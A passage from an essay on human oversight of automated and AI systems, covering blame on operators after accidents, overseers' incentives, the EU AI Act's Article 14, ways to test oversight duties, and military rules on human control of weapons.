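Operators don't always get the blame for accidents. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of these accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news before anyone understands its cause.

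Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe, a less clear example because an attentive operator could probably have avoided it or made it less severe. Even so, the legal consequences were uneven for the operator and the company. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although the NTSB later found serious failings at the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

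Fear of blame changes how overseers behave. A supervisor who expects trouble for every wrong payment they approve, but none for turning away an honest customer, has a reason to refuse whenever they are in doubt. Written instructions can have a similar effect. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely a person followed the instructions will matter if an AI system causes harm and someone questions whether the organisation complied with the Act. That gives overseers a reason to follow the instructions even in cases they don't fit, where the overseers' own judgment should be most useful.

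Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, suggests borrowing from democracies, which limit officials' power because any official may be incompetent or self-interested. Overseers would serve for limited periods, make some decisions collectively and give reasons for them, and others could challenge the results. Oversight would then depend less on any one person, but urgent cases may not leave time for collective decisions.

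### What a legal duty could change

Much of this criticism concerns rules that assign a person to oversee a finished system. Article 14 also regulates how companies build the system, and in several of the accidents described earlier, people lacked equipment or information that a law could require, such as a better monitoring display at Knight Capital. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for these improvements if customers can't see the difference until something goes wrong, so a legal duty may be the only way to get companies to make them.

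In principle, the Act also addresses part of Green's second argument. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't offer an overseer as a substitute for an accurate system. But a provider could try to satisfy Article 14 with little effort, by adding a stop button and putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

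Researchers could test which side is right by planting the same errors in the work of similar organisations before and after the duties start, and comparing how many the overseers catch and correct. The postponed dates would provide a comparison group, because for eight months the duties will apply to systems in the listed fields but not to AI built into products. The comparison would be imperfect, since the two groups differ and some companies will prepare early.

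Better detection alone wouldn't settle the argument. Green's second argument would gain support if agencies began adopting systems they had previously rejected as too unreliable and cited human oversight as the reason. Elish's concern would be justified if employers disciplined overseers after failures while providers and managers faced no penalty. Nobody can collect this evidence for the Act itself until the duties apply.

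### Military rules

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Many people who want stricter rules call for "meaningful human control", though Green notes that there is no consensus on what that means.

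Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China said in its account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

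Requiring human involvement would rule out a weapon that fires unsupervised, but it wouldn't have prevented the Patriot crew from shooting down the British Tornado in 2003, because people made that decision based on wrong information.
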